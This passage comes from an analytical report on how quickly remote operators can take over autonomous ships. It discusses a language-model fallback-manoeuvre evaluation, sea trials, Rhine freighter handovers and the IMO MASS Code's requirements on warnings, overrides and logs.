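| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | almost none |

Even the best model chose an unacceptable option in 13 of the 40 scenes. It beat the simple starboard rule by seven scenes, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (52–80 percent against 35–65), so the advantage could be partly luck. The researchers also picked it as the best of many models on these same pictures, which tends to overstate the best model's performance. In 22 scenes, the raters did not accept holding position, so a ship that always stops while it waits for its operator would often do the wrong thing.

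For the ten fires, the researchers also simulated where the chosen path would lead. After a minute, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire than at the start, whereas keeping its course would have taken it 4.3 metres closer. One scene accounts for 19.5 of the 35 metres gained, and the other nine average less than 2 metres each.

The models did worst on small, inconspicuous hazards. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64 percent of those about diver's flags and 30 percent of those about people in the water, but only 1 percent of those about fires. Models often mistook a flag or a swimmer for a buoy or clutter. Some then advised slowing down and keeping clear, which sounds like a sensible response to a hazard the model had not recognised. An operator who has just arrived would find it hard to tell such an answer from a well-founded one.

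### False alarms and the first alert

The fallback starts only after an alert. Christensen and colleagues adapted a faster monitor to raise it. The monitor describes each camera picture in one sentence and compares that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. If the sentence isn't similar enough to any of them, the monitor raises the alert. This can catch hazards that the navigation software would pass over without requesting a takeover.

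The monitor detected all ten artificial hazards in a small test and gave false alarms on about 4 percent of 100 ordinary pictures. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69 percent. The false alarms may be the bigger problem. The monitor processes a picture every one or two seconds, or 1,800 to 3,600 an hour, so a 4 percent rate would produce 72 to 144 false alarms an hour. In actual use, false alarms would come in clusters because consecutive pictures look alike. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before calling an operator, but that would shorten the warning. Because the test used unrelated pictures, it can't show how many calls an operator would receive in a day.

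### Five runs on the water

The team ran the sequence five times on milliAmpere1, with a diver's flag on a blue buoy. A researcher raised each alert by hand. The model, GPT-5 with medium reasoning, took about 30 seconds. In the run the paper describes in detail, it recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel. The operator then took control from the centre and steered to the dock. All five participants did this without a collision, although three had never driven a boat.

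The runs show that the parts work together on a real vessel, but they don't provide a takeover time. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would need to take over, and brought each one to the controls only after the vessel had begun its manoeuvre. They also asked participants to imagine being in charge of ten ferries, but there was only one.

The interviews were more informative about the handover. Participants had the camera view on one screen and the map on another, and they missed information on one while watching the other. Several were unsure when the system had first detected the hazard. They also found the model's text too long to read during the handover. Its three parts can total 45 words, which take about 11 seconds to read at four words a second. That is more than half of the shorter time budget in the NTNU ferry experiment.

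The 30-second delay mattered little here because the method assumes that the vessel starts from rest. A ship at 18 knots would travel 278 metres before the model chose a path. Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that responds in under 10 seconds and running it again as the situation develops, followed by a slower model if time allows. This seems right, although they did not test repeated decisions.

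### Planned handovers on a Rhine freighter

Some inland vessels already switch between a skipper on board and an operator ashore. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) assessed the risks for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for the main waterways. They watched remote operations in the port of Rotterdam, once from on board and once from the control centre, consulted experts and analysed data from a 96-metre freighter on the Rhine.

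Between late September 2024 and early March 2025, control of the freighter changed hands 14 times, and operators ashore steered it for seven hours in total. Six of the changes were brief tests. The other eight came in pairs, one pair on each of four days, with 77 to 116 minutes between the two changes, so they probably mark the start and end of four remotely controlled trips.

The researchers examined the engine, rudder and thruster settings for three minutes before and after each handover, because a sudden correction could mean that the new operator had misjudged the situation. They found no sign of an emergency. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since eight smooth handovers are compatible with a true problem rate above one in three.

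The procedure also made these handovers easy, because the crew set the engines to idle and the rudder to zero before control passed. For planned handovers in general, Schipper and Hijdra recommend a stretch of water with no bends, bridges, locks or other traffic, and an extra lookout, because the procedure distracts both operators from navigation. A takeover request is likely to come in the opposite conditions, since traffic or an obstacle may be the reason for it.

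Designers of autonomous ships would most like to know how often a working ship requests help and how quickly its operators respond. The freighter's records can't show either, because the crew and the centre planned the handovers in advance. Schipper and Hijdra also looked for problems around each handover instead of timing responses.

### Three minutes to reach the wheelhouse

Schipper and Hijdra also considered an emergency in which the operator ashore has to give up control while the skipper, called the boatmaster on inland vessels, is elsewhere on board. Control passes the other way, from shore to ship, but the timing problem is the same. The boatmaster has to reach the wheelhouse, talk to the operator, understand the situation and take control. The researchers assume this takes at least three minutes.

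They conclude that the vessel must be able to hold a safe position or track by itself for that long. If it can't, a competent person has to stay in the wheelhouse, and the operator ashore should keep steering until somebody on board activates the emergency switch. The operator should not have a button that ends remote control immediately. A track pilot, which steers an inland vessel along a set line, does not qualify as a fallback unless it can also detect and avoid other vessels and bridges. At 10 kilometres per hour, a freighter covers 500 metres in three minutes, which on a river may include a bend and a bridge.

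The formal model would need the boatmaster's maximum response time, but the three minutes are an assumed minimum. The figure is close to the average that ship masters reported for emergencies, and many of them needed longer.

The study's recommendations for calling help are more useful than its number. They are to give the operator a quick way to call the boatmaster, and to have a second person come to the wheelhouse or join the operator ashore, so that one can steer while the other works out what has happened. The second person could shorten the time to a safe response even if the boatmaster arrived no sooner.

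### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the timetable for the MASS Code, a common set of rules for companies that want to run such ships at sea. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and governments can apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. An experience-building phase comes between the two versions. The committee was due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to develop a framework for that phase, and the results are meant to feed into the drafting of the mandatory version in 2028.

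The Code covers cargo ships, so it doesn't apply to a passenger ferry like the one in Trondheim. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that IMO will look at passenger ships as it gains experience.

The Code does not specify a duration for a takeover. For each point that affects the handover, IMO states a goal and lets the company and the flag state (the country that registers the ship) set the figure.

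| Point | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Ample time and enough information for the operator to understand the situation and take control | How long "ample" is |
| Alerts | An alert when a critical system exceeds its limits or is about to | How far ahead "about to" reaches |
| Override | Simple, independent controls that give control immediately | How soon somebody must be there to use them |
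| Fallback | A predefined state that the company can test, without intolerable risk | How quickly the ship must reach it |
| Transfer | One location in control at a time, clearly shown, with no loss of control in between | How long the transfer may take |

"Ample time" means roughly the same as Rødseth and colleagues' condition T_DL > T_MR. But the Code does not require the automation to calculate a deadline or the company to state how long its operators take, so a company could call its warning ample without comparing the two times.

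The master keeps responsibility for the ship in every mode and must have the means to intervene. The master may be ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. When command passes to a centre or between centres, the new master must first have enough time to gain situation awareness. This requirement suits a planned change of watch but is harder to meet when a ship calls for help unexpectedly.

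The adopted provision on override omits the words "at all times", which were in the 2024 draft. It requires an override at the places where people can control navigation, and still requires control to be available immediately. The practical difference is probably small. Under either version, a joystick that gains full authority only gradually, like the one on milliAmpere1, might need to be checked against the requirement for immediate control.

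### Provisions that are hard to apply

One provision of the Code could rule out on-call operators. It says that the people responsible for an autonomous ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over its functions without risk to the outcome. A strict reading excludes anyone who is asleep, but a looser one allows a sleeping operator if the ship can wait long enough. The Code also calls for an "appropriate and effective" watch and for duties that keep watchkeepers attentive, but does not specify whether a watch can be effective when nobody is looking at the screens. Flag states will have to settle these questions and may reach different answers.

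IMO wants a ship that leaves its operational envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and alert its crew and remote operators. The company must assess the risk of each such state, and a ship may need more than one, which is sensible because stopping is often the wrong response. Christensen and colleagues argue that their system fits the draft Code because its language model only picks from approved types of manoeuvre. But the system draws new paths at each alert, and the model picks which one to follow. A flag state would have to decide whether "predefined" applies only to the approved types of manoeuvre or also to the model's choice, and how many scenes a company must test before it can rely on that choice.

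Under the Code's chapter on alerts, an alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Where practicable, there should be only one alert for each situation. A station that shows alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and be able to pass selected ships to another station. Being able to pass ships on matters because an operator dealing with one ship's emergency can't also give ample attention to another. Under the Code, a centre approved to control one ship may need a fresh review before it takes on a second.

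### Logs that could supply the missing times

Records from ships that follow the Code could eventually show how long takeovers take in practice. IMO asks for logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote control and automated decisions where these apply. The record-keeping section does not specifically mention the times at which a takeover is requested, the operator responds or a fallback starts. A complete record should contain all three, but if companies start timing takeovers at different points, their figures will be as hard to compare as those in the research literature.

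Companies need to keep their logs for only 30 days. Flag states and accident investigators can ask for them, but if they ask only after accidents, the surviving records will mostly be of handovers that went wrong and won't show how many went well. The experience-building phase would also need records of routine handovers. Work on the mandatory Code is due in 2028, and by then any 2026 logs kept only for the minimum period will have been deleted.

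### Goals or a fixed minimum

Morgan defends the decision to set goals instead of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology is changing faster than the rules can and that a prescriptive code written in 2026 might be obsolete before it became mandatory.

The differences between ships are an even better argument against a single warning time. Suppose a rule required 60 seconds' warning before a collision. The simulated Trondheim ferry detects boats at about 40 metres, and a boat at 5 knots covers that distance in 16 seconds, so the ferry would fail. That might be fair, since its operators did badly with 20 seconds. But a cargo ship that needs three minutes to turn clear would pass if it gave 60 seconds' warning, even though its operator could no longer prevent the collision. Measuring the warning time to the last safe manoeuvre, rather than to the collision, would solve this problem.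 But a single figure would still be too short for an operator who has to get out of bed, or needlessly long for one who is already watching.

Companies can also treat a minimum warning time as a target. If the rule requires only two minutes, a company whose ship could give five might program it to give two, because that would mean fewer false alarms.

The first argument for a minimum is that nobody can test whether a time is "ample". The company, the flag state and an investigator may each understand the word differently, and the investigator will give an opinion only after something has gone wrong. Companies also have a reason to assume quick responses, because operators who respond quickly can look after more ships. Since shipowners can choose where to register their ships, a flag state that insists on a long warning may lose business to one that does not.

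IMO has set time limits for a similar problem. Its 2002 standard for bridge watch alarms specifies how many seconds may pass before the alarm calls a second person. It does not limit how long that person takes to arrive and understand the situation, which is much harder to regulate.

A workable minimum handover time would probably apply only to the operator's part, because the time someone needs to wake up, reach the desk and understand the screen depends less on the ship than manoeuvring time does. A rule could set one value for operators at the controls, another for those elsewhere in the centre and a third for those asleep, and let the designer add the manoeuvring time. Small experiments suggest that 20 seconds is too short even for someone at the controls, but nobody has measured the slowest responses well enough to put these values in a binding treaty, where a bad number would be difficult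 to change.

During the voluntary phase, flag states could instead require each company to declare its own figures: the response time it assumes, how often its operators may exceed it, and how long the ship can manage alone. These figures could go on the Code's certificate forms, which already list the conditions in which a ship enters each fallback state and describe each approved centre, including the conditions for transferring control. The Code also calls for remote operators to take part in realistic tests before certification, and it does not accept simulation as a substitute for full-scale trials. A flag state could have the company time its operators in those trials, including some who do not know when the takeover request will come.
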